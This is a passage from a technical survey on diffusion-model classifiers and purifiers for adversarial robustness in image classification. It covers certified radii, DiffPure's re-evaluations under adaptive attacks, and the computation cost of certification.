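In all the systems so far, the diffusion model cleans the image and a separate classifier labels it. A class-conditional diffusion model can do both. It receives a label such as "dog" along with the noisy image, and it removes the noise better when the label is right. Comparing how well it removes the noise under each label is therefore a way to classify the image.

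### Classifying by prediction error

*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) showed that this works with any class-conditional diffusion model and needs no further training. The procedure has four steps:

1. Add noise to the image.
2. Run the model once for each candidate label, and measure the squared error of its noise prediction.
3. Repeat with other random draws and noise levels.
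4. Return the label with the smallest average error.

Suppose images are single numbers and there are three classes with one image each: the cat is 1, the dog is 0 and the horse is −1. An attacker has changed the cat to 0.8. At a noise level of 1, a random draw of 0.5 turns this input into 1.3. A perfect model given the label "cat" estimates the clean image as 1, because that is the only cat, so it predicts the noise as 0.3.

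| Label given to the model | Estimated clean image | Predicted noise | Squared error (true noise 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| Dog | 0 | 1.3 | 0.64 |
| Horse | −1 | 2.3 | 3.24 |

The classifier predicts "cat". Every draw gives the same errors in this example, but a real class contains many images, so the errors vary between draws and the procedure has to average them.

The connection with probability comes from the evidence lower bound, the quantity from which the training loss of diffusion models derives. Let h(x_t, y) be the model's estimate of the clean image under label y, where x_t is x plus noise of level σ_t. Then

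log p(x|y) ≥ C − sum over t of w_t·(average of ‖h(x_t, y) − x‖²),

with weights w_t = (σ_{t+1} − σ_t)/σ_{t+1}³. The constant C is the same for every label. If all labels are equally common and the bound is close to the true value, Bayes' rule makes the probability of y proportional to e raised to minus its weighted error. In the example, adding up the errors over all noise levels from 0.5 upwards gives 0.08 for the cat, 1.28 for the dog and 6.48 for the horse. The probabilities are then 77%, 23% and 0.1%, which is exactly what Bayes' rule gives for a number measured with a Gaussian error of 0.5.

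The theory fits real images less well. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) compared several weightings on 512 CIFAR-10 images. The theoretical weights gave an accuracy of 44.5%, equal weights gave 85.8%, and the weights used to train the model gave 94.9%. The theoretical weights probably do poorly because they are largest at the lightest noise, which the model can remove about equally well under any label. Bayes' rule motivates the method, but the most accurate version does not faithfully calculate probabilities.

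### The Robust Diffusion Classifier

In 2023, Huanran Chen and colleagues built the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC), a defence based on this idea. It adjusts the input in small steps to make it more likely under the diffusion model, which should undo some of the attack, and then classifies the result. They reported that it labelled 73.24% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attacks that could change every colour value by up to 8/255. RDC was not trained on adversarial examples, so they expected it to generalise to unfamiliar kinds of attack.

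That figure is empirical and hard to check. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, excludes defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop at test time, and RDC uses both. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), adaptive attacks frequently break such defences, and testing them properly takes more care and computation. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) ran AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, against a classifier made from the image generator Stable Diffusion. It found the classifier highly robust without special training, and more robust after further training with the correct labels. This supports the general idea that diffusion models can be robust classifiers, but it does not re-evaluate RDC.

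RDC is also slow. *ADBM* (2024), which presents a competing defence that cleans images before classification, reports that RDC needs several hundred times as much computation as that defence. It also states that RDC can't protect an existing classifier, because RDC replaces the classifier.

### A certificate from the Lipschitz constant

Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether stronger attacks would defeat diffusion classifiers, so they looked for a proof of robustness. Their first certificate applies to the plain diffusion classifier, without RDC's adjustment of the input or a vote. It relies on a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most L·r.

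Ordinary neural networks have no useful limit of this kind. The diffusion classifier has one because each class's error is an average over Gaussian noise. Like the vote in randomized smoothing, this average changes slowly when x moves, however erratic the network is at individual points. The proof also needs the errors to be bounded, which clipping the network's output to the range from 0 to 1 ensures. The image x enters the error a second time as the target of the prediction, which adds a small term. The resulting constant is

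L = (1/(2√2))·(√(2/π) + 2/√D)·(average over t of w_t/σ_t),

where D is the number of colour values. On CIFAR-10 the term with D is 0.04, compared with 0.80 for the term before it, and it shrinks as images grow. For given weights and noise levels, the constant therefore does not increase with the size of the image.

Let pA and pB now be the probabilities that the diffusion classifier assigns to its top two classes, rather than shares of a vote. An attack of length r can lower pA by at most L·r and raise pB by at most L·r, so the answer stays the same up to

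R = (pA − pB)/(2L).

For example, if L is 1.3 and the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, the radius is 0.27. In practice, pA and pB are again confidence bounds from samples.

These certificates are very small. Even with pA = 1 and pB = 0, the radius cannot exceed about 0.39. The average radius was 0.0002 with the theoretical weights and 0.009 with equal weights. Ignoring all noise levels up to 0.5 raised it to 0.156, because the average changes more slowly under heavy noise. Chen and colleagues warn that this change may enlarge the certificate while reducing actual robustness, since heavily noised images are harder to classify.

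The bound is loose because it assumes the output changes at the maximum rate all the way from x to the attacked image. A ceiling of 0.39 corresponds to a constant of about 1.3, but Chen and colleagues searched for the steepest slope on CIFAR-10 and found none above 0.02. A search cannot prove that no steeper slope exists, so the 0.02 figure does not give a certificate.

Randomized smoothing has a similar weak form, which assumes one maximum slope everywhere and cannot certify more than 1.25σ. The usual formula, which uses Φ⁻¹, is stronger because its bound on the slope depends on the current vote share. If the top class has 99.9% of the votes, the weak form gives a radius of 1.25σ and the usual formula gives 3.09σ. Chen and colleagues therefore used smoothing to obtain larger certificates.

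### An evidence bound for noisy images

Smoothing needs a base classifier that accepts noisy copies. The plain diffusion classifier does not qualify, because its error formula treats the input as a clean image. Denoising each copy first would be one solution. Chen and colleagues instead derived an evidence bound for the noisy copy itself, which they write as x_τ, where σ_τ is the smoothing noise level. The derivation follows the one for clean images:

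1. Write the probability of x_τ as the total probability of all the paths by which reverse diffusion could arrive there from pure noise.
2. Rewrite this total as an average over paths that start at x_τ and add more noise. Each path contributes its probability under the model divided by its probability under the noising process.
3. Take the logarithm. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, which gives a lower bound.
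4. Use Bayes' rule to turn each noising step around. The bound then becomes a sum over steps, and each term compares the model's step from x_{t+1} back to x_t with the correct step for someone who knows x_τ.
5. Both steps have Gaussian distributions, so each comparison reduces to the squared distance between their means, multiplied by a weight.

With v_t = σ_t², the two means are

correct mean = ((v_{t+1} − v_t)·x_τ + (v_t − v_τ)·x_{t+1})/(v_{t+1} − v_τ),

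model's mean = ((v_{t+1} − v_t)·h(x_{t+1}, y) + v_t·x_{t+1})/v_{t+1}.

For example, if v_τ, v_t and v_{t+1} are 1, 2 and 3, the correct mean lies halfway between x_{t+1} and x_τ. The model's mean lies a third of the way from x_{t+1} to its estimate of the clean image. A label scores well if the model's estimates for that label bring the two means close together at many steps. When v_τ is 0 and the steps are small, the bound becomes the bound for clean images.

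Chen and colleagues call the classifier based on this bound the Exact Posterior Noised Diffusion Classifier (EPNDC). The weights derived from the theory again worked poorly. At σ = 0.25, they gave an accuracy of 67.5%, and ignoring noise levels up to 1 raised it to 82.8%. Chen and colleagues ran this comparison on the same 512 test images that they later certified, so the EPNDC results may be slightly too high.

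Their other version, the Approximated Posterior Noised Diffusion Classifier (APNDC), replaces the correct mean with a simpler target. It denoises x_τ once without a label, adds further noise to x_τ, and compares the estimate under each label with the first denoised image:

score of y = −(sum over t of w_t·‖h(x_t, y) − h(x_τ)‖²).

APNDC approximates the average evidence over many noisy copies of the denoised image, rather than the evidence for x_τ alone. It therefore acts like an ensemble of EPNDC classifiers but needs only one extra call to the network. As with DensePure, the certificate does not depend on how accurate these approximations are.

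### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues certified 512 CIFAR-10 images using 10,000 noisy copies of each. Their diffusion model, a version of EDM with 55 million parameters, used no extra training data. The table compares their reported certified accuracy, in per cent, with that of the denoise-then-classify systems from earlier sections, which used 100,000 copies per image.

| System on CIFAR-10 | Extra data | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
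|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS, off-the-shelf Wide-ResNet | No | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| DDS, fine-tuned Wide-ResNet | No | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| DensePure | Yes | 76.6 | 64.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
| FT-CADIS | Yes | 80.3 | 68.4 | 54.5 | 39.9 |
| Denoising, then plain diffusion classifier | No | 68.8 | 53.1 | 41.2 | 25.6 |
| EPNDC, 100 timesteps | No | 77.4 | 60.0 | 35.7 | 24.4 |
| APNDC, 100 timesteps | No | 80.7 | 68.8 | 50.8 | 35.2 |
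| APNDC, 1,000 timesteps | No | 82.2 | 70.7 | 54.5 | 38.2 |

Among systems that use no extra data, APNDC clearly leads at small radii. At radius 0.5, it is 15 points ahead of DDS with an off-the-shelf Wide-ResNet and seven points ahead of the fine-tuned version. Chen and colleagues emphasise its lead over DensePure, which is six points at radius 0.5 but less than one point at radius 1.0. APNDC also has higher clean accuracy than DensePure, at 91.2% against 87.6%.

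The comparison omits FT-CADIS, a stronger competitor. FT-CADIS is within about two points of APNDC at every radius, roughly the standard error for 512 images. But it fine-tunes a classifier with extra pretraining data, while APNDC uses one diffusion model as published.

APNDC also used fewer noisy copies of each input, which makes large radii harder to certify. More copies would probably have helped it most at a radius of 0.75, just below the largest radius it could certify with that many copies at σ = 0.25.

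Denoising each copy and then applying the plain diffusion classifier reaches only 53.1% at radius 0.5, compared with 68.8% for APNDC with 100 timesteps. Both methods use diffusion models for the whole task, so how they handle the noise matters. The plain classifier also compares labels at very light noise levels, where errors left by the denoiser may cause wrong predictions, whereas APNDC uses only levels above that of the noisy copy.

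### Certified accuracy on small ImageNet images

For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels because they had no class-conditional model for 256 by 256. They again certified 512 images, but with only 1,000 noisy copies of each, a tenth of the number used for the other systems in the table. They retrained the competing classifiers at 64 by 64 because no earlier work had published code for that size.

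| System on ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on plain noise | 37.3 | 26.6 | – | – |
| Classifier trained for consistent predictions | 36.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 | 16.6 |
| DDS | 37.5 | 30.7 | 24.6 | – |
| DensePure | 35.4 | 29.3 | 26.0 | 18.6 |
| APNDC | 46.3 | 38.3 | 35.2 | 32.8 |

APNDC leads by seven to nine points up to radius 0.75 and by 14 points at 1.0, well beyond sampling error. But DDS and DensePure used small convolutional classifiers and no extra data in this comparison. On full-size images, most of the DDS record came from the much stronger BEiT classifier, so the table does not show how APNDC would compare with the best denoise-then-classify system.

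The small images are also a serious limitation for anyone working with full-size photographs. At radius 0.5, DDS with BEiT certified 71.1% of full-size images, while APNDC certified 38.3% of the small ones. Chen and colleagues note that even light noise can make low-resolution images unclassifiable when there are many classes.

### Why more classes cost more

A diffusion classifier has to run the network under every candidate label. The number of calls for one certificate is roughly

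noisy copies × timesteps × classes.

For CIFAR-10 with 100 timesteps, this takes 10,000 × 100 × 10, or ten million, calls. Chen and colleagues give 100 million, but both this figure and their figure for DensePure are ten times too high, so the ratio between them is right. This version needs a quarter of DensePure's calls and certifies four points more at radii 0.25 and 0.5. The most accurate version, with 1,000 timesteps, needs two and a half times as many calls as DensePure.

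Earlier attempts to use fewer timesteps failed because the prediction errors vary so much between random draws. Suppose one noisy image gives errors of 10.0 for "cat" and 10.3 for "dog", while a harder one gives 12.0 and 12.3. "Cat" has the lower error on both images, but testing "cat" on the hard image and "dog" on the easy one would favor "dog". Chen and colleagues therefore use the same noisy images for all classes, which largely cancels out the difficulty of each draw. Eight timesteps were then enough to maintain accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. For certification, reducing the timesteps from 1,000 to 100 lowered certified accuracy by between 1.5 and 3.7 points.

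Even this is too slow for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. At 100 timesteps and 1,000 copies, one certificate would take 100 million calls, or about 35 days on a single consumer graphics card. RDC's designers had suggested a model that predicts for all classes at once, but it would need separate training. Chen and colleagues instead discard unlikely classes early, in a procedure they call sift-and-refine. They test all classes at a few timesteps, drop those whose error exceeds the lowest by more than a set threshold, and test only the rest at the remaining timesteps, so easy images finish sooner because fewer classes are left.

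A variant with a fixed schedule tests all 1,000 classes at two timesteps, the best 500 at three more, the best 80 at ten more and the best 40 at another 35. This takes 5,700 calls instead of the 50,000 needed to test every class at all 50 timesteps. The variant reached 59.2% accuracy, the highest of the 16 schedules that Chen and colleagues tried.

Sift-and-refine cut the time for one ImageNet certificate thirtyfold, to about 28 hours, although the paper's introduction gives a factor of 1,000. Chen and colleagues estimate three and a half days for DensePure, but that total is longer only because DensePure used ten times as many noisy copies. APNDC takes about 100 seconds per copy and DensePure about 30. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits of their method are mainly theoretical for now. In practice they would prefer the plain diffusion classifier, which they expect to be more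 robust than either noised version even though its proven radius is smaller.

### Later work

Several later papers tried to reduce the computation needed to classify images with generative models, mostly without providing certificates. *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) trains a new classifier with only four diffusion timesteps and tests it against attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced ImageNet. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) avoids comparing labels by training a small classifier on the internal features of a frozen diffusion model. This gives some robustness, but less than that of the best adversarially trained networks. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) builds a classifier from a different family of image generators.

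Among certified methods, *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* avoids testing every label but, unlike APNDC, requires a new training run.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* uses a diffusion model during adversarial training, both to generate extra images and to guide the classifier's internal features. It reports that this combination consistently improves robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The finished classifier runs without a diffusion model, but its robustness is empirical rather than certified.

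## Diffusion purification without a certificate and its results under attack

A diffusion model can also clean an image once before classification, without a vote or a certificate. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method as DiffPure. It takes much less computation than denoised smoothing and is meant for larger perturbations than the certificates usually cover. But its robustness is only empirical, and stronger tests have repeatedly lowered the estimate. On CIFAR-10, measured robustness fell from 71% in 2022 to 47% in 2023, and to 17% in a later test that gave the attacker ten tries.

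### How DiffPure works

DiffPure takes an image that an attacker may have altered and processes it in three steps:

1. Add the amount of noise that belongs to a chosen timestep t*.
2. Run reverse diffusion from t* down to a clean image.
3. Classify the result once with an ordinary classifier.

Purification uses both networks as published. The noise has to be strong enough to mask the perturbation but weak enough to leave the subject recognisable. Against ℓ∞ attacks, Nie and colleagues used 100 of 1,000 timesteps on CIFAR-10, equivalent to a smoothing noise level of about 0.17. On ImageNet they used 150 timesteps, equivalent to a level of about 0.26, which is close to the lowest level commonly used in denoised smoothing.

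They support the method with two theorems. By the first, adding noise always brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean images. The second limits how far the purified image can be from the clean one:

‖purified − clean‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1)·C + γ·S.

Here δ is the perturbation, γ grows with t*, C depends mainly on the number of colour values, and S limits the size of the score. The bound is never smaller than the perturbation, so it cannot show that purification brings an image closer to the original. It is also loose, because with the CIFAR-10 settings the middle term alone is about 13 on the usual colour scale, while an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74.

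Yoon, Hwang and Lee built a similar defence in 2021, in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*. Their system combined several runs into one prediction. Each run moved the image in small steps guided by a score network, rather than through DiffPure's sequence of forward noising and reverse diffusion.

### Why DiffPure has no certified radius

DiffPure and denoised smoothing both begin by adding Gaussian noise, so part of the smoothing theorem also applies to DiffPure. Let p be the probability that a single run gives image x the correct label. Everything after the first step depends only on the noisy image, so an attack of length r can lower Φ⁻¹(p) by at most r/σ. If p is 0.977 and σ is 0.17, an attack of length 0.1 leaves p at 0.92 or more. The guaranteed minimum falls to 0.17 at length 0.5 and is practically zero at 1.74.

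DiffPure lacks the vote and the confidence bound needed to turn this limit into a certificate. It draws one copy of the image and returns that copy's label, so it doesn't estimate p for the image and can label the same image differently on different runs. DensePure adds both steps to a similar pipeline and certifies it.

### The results reported in 2022

Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a system labels correctly under attack. They used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and targets the whole pipeline. The table gives their results under AutoAttack, as percentages of 512 images from each dataset.

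| Dataset and largest perturbation | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 89.0 | 70.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 91.0 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 67.8 | 40.9 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 71.2 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | DeiT-S, a small vision Transformer | 73.6 | 43.2 |

The best classifier of the same design adversarially trained without extra data had reached 65.2% in the first row. DiffPure also seemed to handle attacks it had not been prepared for. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it kept 55% accuracy under an attack that shifts pixels instead of recolouring them, while a classifier trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 5%.

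When Nie and colleagues replaced random reverse diffusion with a deterministic version, clean accuracy rose slightly, to 90.8%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. They suspected that a defence with less randomness is easier to attack. The result left open whether randomness protected the image or only made the attack harder to compute.

### Why the early tests overstated robustness

Most strong attacks calculate how a small change to each colour value would affect the classifier's error, then change the image accordingly. In DiffPure, this calculation has to pass back through a long chain of network calls. Storing the whole chain takes too much memory, so early tests used approximations.

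The crudest method ignores the purifier when calculating the derivatives, as if it returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this works fairly well for simple filters such as blurring or JPEG compression, which barely change a clean image. A diffusion model changes even clean images considerably, so the approximation gives the attacker misleading derivatives. Nie and colleagues used the better adjoint method, which solves a second equation to recover the derivatives. It is exact in theory, but numerical errors build up along the chain.

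Randomness adds to the difficulty, because every run gives different derivatives and the attacker has to average several. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*. DiffPure still classified 69% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when the attack used one run for each calculation, and 56% when it averaged ten. With twenty runs and ten times as many attack steps, the figure fell to 49%. A test with too few runs or steps can therefore make the defence look much stronger than it is. Thorough tests take a lot of computation, though, and the paper's strongest test on 1,024 ImageNet images took about a week on eight graphics cards.

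### The re-evaluations of 2023

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with derivatives from a shortened version of the denoising process. With the same type of attack, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 74.4% to 46.8%. It was 63.6% under AutoAttack, so the field's standard benchmark was also too weak for this defence. The robust accuracy of Yoon and colleagues' system fell from 66.9% to 33.5%.

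GDMP, another diffusion purifier from 2022, had the largest drop in accuracy, from 75.6% to 24.1%. During reverse diffusion, it compares the image with the input and steers the image towards the input to preserve the subject. This guidance raised clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under the new attack, which was 38.4% without guidance and only 6.9% when the guidance used a different measure of similarity. This is probably because steering towards the input also preserves the attacker's changes.

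On ImageNet, Lee and Kim's attack left DiffPure with a ResNet-50 at 38.7%, only slightly below the original 40.9%. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) lowered that to 28.1%. Its attack disturbs the intermediate images as well as the final label, and saves memory by recomputing parts of the chain when needed. On CIFAR-10 it reached 46.9%, almost exactly Lee and Kim's figure, and *ADBM* later reported 45.8% with its own version of the attack. In all three separately designed tests, about 46% of the CIFAR-10 images survived a single try at 8/255.

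For ℓ2 perturbations of length 0.5, the two 2023 studies report different results. Kang and colleagues reduced robust accuracy from 78.6% to 64.1%, whereas Lee and Kim measured 79.5%, about the same as the original result. These perturbations are much shorter than ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 can be, so the original test may have been more accurate for ℓ2 than for ℓ∞.

### One try and repeated tries

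All these figures come from running the defence once on each finished adversarial image. A randomised defence can label an image correctly on that run and incorrectly on the next. If an attacked image gets the correct label with probability 0.9, submitting it once fools the system 10% of the time, but submitting it ten times fools the system at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

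*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) therefore reported both the average accuracy over ten runs and the share of images that all ten runs label correctly. The average applies when an attacker has one chance, for example to get a harmful image past a filter that blocks the sender after a failed attempt. The share applies when the attacker can resubmit the same image, as in repeated login attempts.

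DiffHammer also handles randomness differently. A perturbation that fools some runs may not fool others, so derivatives averaged across runs can partly cancel out. The attack therefore looks for the largest group of runs with a common weakness and concentrates on those. The table shows the results on 512 CIFAR-10 images, in per cent.

| Defence | Attack | Average of ten runs | All ten runs correct |
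|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | None | 91.0 | 76.6 |
| DiffPure | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 42.5 | 22.7 |
| DiffPure | ℓ2 0.5 | 74.5 | 41.4 |
| GDMP | None | 93.3 | 83.8 |
| GDMP | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 41.6 | 27.5 |

Even without an attack, DiffPure mislabels almost a quarter of the images at least once in ten runs. These errors partly explain its low accuracy under repeated tries, since an attacker can keep trying until one occurs.

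Wang and colleagues also tested the clean-up step of the Robust Diffusion Classifier in front of an ordinary classifier. Average robustness was only 16.2% at a perturbation size of 8/255. They suspect that the full system's reported robustness of 73.24% comes mainly from its diffusion classifier, which they did not attack.

### Corrected derivatives and smoother perturbations

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found faults in the code that earlier attacks used to calculate derivatives. In some cases the backward calculation used slightly different timesteps from the forward one, and in others it left out the effect of guidance. They corrected these faults and tested 256 images from each dataset.

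On a single try, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 48.1%, no lower than in the 2023 studies. Kassis and colleagues compare this with 62.1% from Liu and colleagues, but Liu and colleagues got that figure with a purifier they had retrained. They measured 56.0% for ordinary DiffPure. The corrections made more difference when the attacker could retry, as the table shows for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The first three rows use a Wide-ResNet-28-10 and the others a larger Wide-ResNet-70-16.

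| Test | What counts as correct | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | One run | 70.6 |
| Lee and Kim | One run | 46.8 |
| Kang and colleagues | One run | 46.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | Average of ten runs | 42.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | All ten runs | 22.7 |
| Kassis and colleagues | All ten runs | 17.2 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Majority of ten runs | 39.5 |

With correct derivatives, DiffHammer's selective method had no clear advantage over a standard attack. It made a majority vote on DiffPure misclassify only three more of the 256 images, and it did worse than the standard attack on GDMP. On ImageNet at 4/255, all eight runs were correct for only 12% to 21% of the images, depending on the classifier and purifier, and a majority of runs were correct for 30% to 33%.

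Kassis and colleagues also prove that an attack with accurate derivatives steers the diffusion model itself towards images that the classifier gets wrong. This undermines the idea that a purifier always returns its input to the set of natural images. The theorem describes what the attack optimises but not how often it succeeds, so the case against DiffPure depends on the experiments.

Their most damaging attack spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels and keeps the perceptual difference below a fixed threshold, with no ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limit. Under this attack, a majority vote on DiffPure classified about 3% of CIFAR-10 images and none of the ImageNet images correctly. An adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure classified 0.8% correctly on CIFAR-10. These results can't be compared directly with those at 8/255 because the attacks have different kinds of limits.

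### Does the protection come from randomness or from denoising?

Liu and colleagues tested this by giving the attacker the random numbers the defence would use. They compared two purifiers, one that adds random noise throughout the process and one that adds it only at the start. Under ordinary attacks, the first classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and the second 42%. When the attacker knew the initial noise, the second lost almost all its robustness. The first kept much of its robustness until the attacker also knew the later noise. Most of the measured protection therefore came from the attacker's uncertainty about the noise.

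An attacker would not normally know these numbers, so the test is mainly useful for separating two effects. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) cites 16.8% as the robust accuracy that remains once the randomness is controlled. The paper describes this as genuine robustness and measures how the diffusion model produces it.

They first found that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the clean ones, contrary to the common explanation of how it works. The average ℓ2 distance rose from about 1.1 to 3.6. They then purified many slightly different versions of the same image. With the random numbers fixed, versions about 1.0 from their common centre ended up 0.24 from it. With new random numbers each time, the distance grew to 3.3.

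The purifier thus shrinks the attacker's change but also moves the whole group of images to a new place that depends on the noise. Liu and Wei found that genuine robustness increased with the amount of shrinking. The shrinking mainly affects changes that make an image look unnatural, while changes that resemble ordinary differences between photographs largely survive. This could help explain why smooth perturbations work so well against diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that purifiers tend to smooth or redirect perturbations and rarely restore the original response.

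### Improved purifiers

Lee and Kim proposed a stronger purifier along with their attack. It purifies the image eight times, with little noise at first and more later, and combines ten such runs. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 46.8% to 55.8%, still below the 66.0% of an adversarially trained classifier in the same test. On ImageNet, the purifier reached 42.2%, higher than DiffPure and the adversarially trained classifiers in the comparison. *Purify++* (2023) used newer diffusion models and tighter control of the randomness, and reported the best purification results on CIFAR-10 at the time.

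Liu and colleagues retrained the diffusion model to remove adversarial perturbations. They reshaped the perturbations to resemble Gaussian noise, so that the model could learn from them without losing its ability to denoise. Retraining raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 56.0% to 62.1%, and from 48.9% to 55.8% under their strongest attack. The retrained model also did better when the attacker knew the random numbers it used, so its denoising had improved. On ImageNet, the gain under the strongest attack was only half a percentage point.

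Lee and Kim found that adding DiffPure to an adversarially trained classifier reduced its robust accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2%, although Nie and colleagues had reported in 2022 that the combination improved robustness. Wang and colleagues saw a similar loss, from 60.0% to about 54% on average, and only 36% of the images were classified correctly in all ten tries. The purifier's output differs from the images the classifier was trained on, which may be why the benefits of the two defences do not add together.

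Some apparent improvements disappeared under correct testing. The MimicDiffusion paper reported a robust accuracy of about 92% for a method that builds a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Standard software does not calculate derivatives through this guidance by default, so the original attack had almost no derivative information to use. Kassis and colleagues added the missing derivatives. Under their attack, a majority of 128 runs was correct for about 26% of the images, and all 128 were correct for 3% to 4%.

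The same doubts about testing apply to newer purifiers. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites evidence that AutoAttack is weaker than other attacks on diffusion defences, but still uses it, with full gradients, so that its results can be compared with those of adversarial training. *TARO* (2026) tested its purifier against the smooth perturbations from *DiffBreak*. Under this attack, DiffPure with a newer diffusion model and one-step denoising both had 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. TARO's purifier was substantially more robust, but earlier purifiers also did well when their designers tested them.

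### What the attacks mean for certified systems

Robustness measured under attack is an upper bound on a system's true robustness, and a better attack can only lower that bound. A certificate gives a lower bound, which no attack can reduce. If someone changed a system's answer inside a certified radius more often than the stated error probability allows, there would have to be a mistake in the code or the calculation.

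For ℓ2 perturbations of length 0.5 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy is already as high as some of the accuracies measured under attack. With DiffPure, between 64% and 79% of the images were still classified correctly on a single try, depending on the attack, and 41% over ten tries. Chen and colleagues certify more than 70% at the same radius with their diffusion classifier, but the certificate applies only to a vote over thousands of noisy copies of each image.

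A single run of a certified system's base classifier has no such protection. Wang and colleagues attacked DiffSmooth's base classifier, which denoises one noisy copy of an image and labels it. At radius 0.5, it was right in 63% of runs, and it labeled 43% of the images correctly in all ten runs. DiffSmooth's certified accuracy with the same type of classifier was 59%. These results are compatible because the correct label can win the vote even if many individual runs are wrong.

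Most of the attacks described here use perturbations larger than the certified radii. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 covers every ℓ∞ change up to about 2.3/255, well short of 8/255, and the gap is even wider on ImageNet. Kassis and colleagues' main objections to certificates are that a perturbation can exceed the certified radius and still be too small to notice, and that certification takes too much computation.

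Their majority vote also illustrates what can happen outside the radius. Each run of DiffPure adds fresh Gaussian noise, so a vote over 128 runs is in effect a smoothed classifier with σ of about 0.17, but no certificate is calculated. Even if all 128 runs agreed, the certified radius could be no more than about 0.28. Smooth perturbations with no limit on their length reduced this system's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 3%.

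## What a certificate costs to compute

Certifying one ImageNet photograph with diffusion denoised smoothing takes about four to nine minutes on a single graphics card. DensePure, at its published settings, would need two and a half days on the slower of the cards used for those figures. Nearly all of this time goes to running the diffusion model. Training a system and predicting labels with it require separate computation, and a method that reduces the computation for one task can require a lot for another.

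### Counting calls

Suppose a system makes N noisy copies of an image and, for each copy, calls the denoiser D times and the classifier C times. If one call takes t_D seconds for the denoiser and t_C for the classifier, then

time per image = N × (D·t_D + C·t_C).

When Zhang and colleagues tested DiffSmooth on an RTX A6000 GPU, one-shot denoising of 10,000 copies of one ImageNet image took 553 seconds, and classifying them with a ResNet-50 took 11 seconds. One call to the diffusion model therefore takes as long as 50 calls to the classifier. On CIFAR-10, where the diffusion model is much smaller, it takes as long as about 13 calls.

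The table applies these times to the published ImageNet settings, all of which use 10,000 copies and a ResNet-50. The DensePure times are calculated from the time a single call takes.

| System | Denoiser calls per copy | Classifier calls per copy | Denoiser calls in total | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained classifier, no denoiser | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 seconds |
| DDS | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 9.4 minutes |
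| DiffSmooth, 21 draws | 1 | 21 | 10,000 | 12.9 minutes |
| DensePure, 10 votes of 2 steps | 20 | 10 | 200,000 | 3.1 hours |
| DensePure, 40 votes of 10 steps | 400 | 40 | 4,000,000 | 62 hours |

Chen and colleagues estimated three and a half days for DensePure, about a third more than the 62 hours in the last row. Xiao and colleagues list the amount of computation as a limitation of their method and suggest the setting in the row above that as an alternative that needs less.

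The number of model calls only roughly predicts running time, because a GPU processes some batches more efficiently than others. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* timed DensePure with five denoising steps on an A800, a data-centre GPU. Each image took 17 minutes with one reconstruction per noisy copy and 52 minutes with five, only about three times as long.

Carlini and colleagues report a latency of 1.5 seconds per ImageNet image on an A100 at a batch size of 32. The 1.5 seconds may cover the whole batch, in which case one copy takes 0.047 seconds and a certificate using 10,000 copies takes just under eight minutes. This reading is an inference, but it fits both the 9.4 minutes on the A6000 and the 3 minutes 52 seconds that DDS took on the A800. If each copy took 1.5 seconds, a certificate would take more than four hours, 27 times as long as Zhang and colleagues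 measured.

### Certifying a test set

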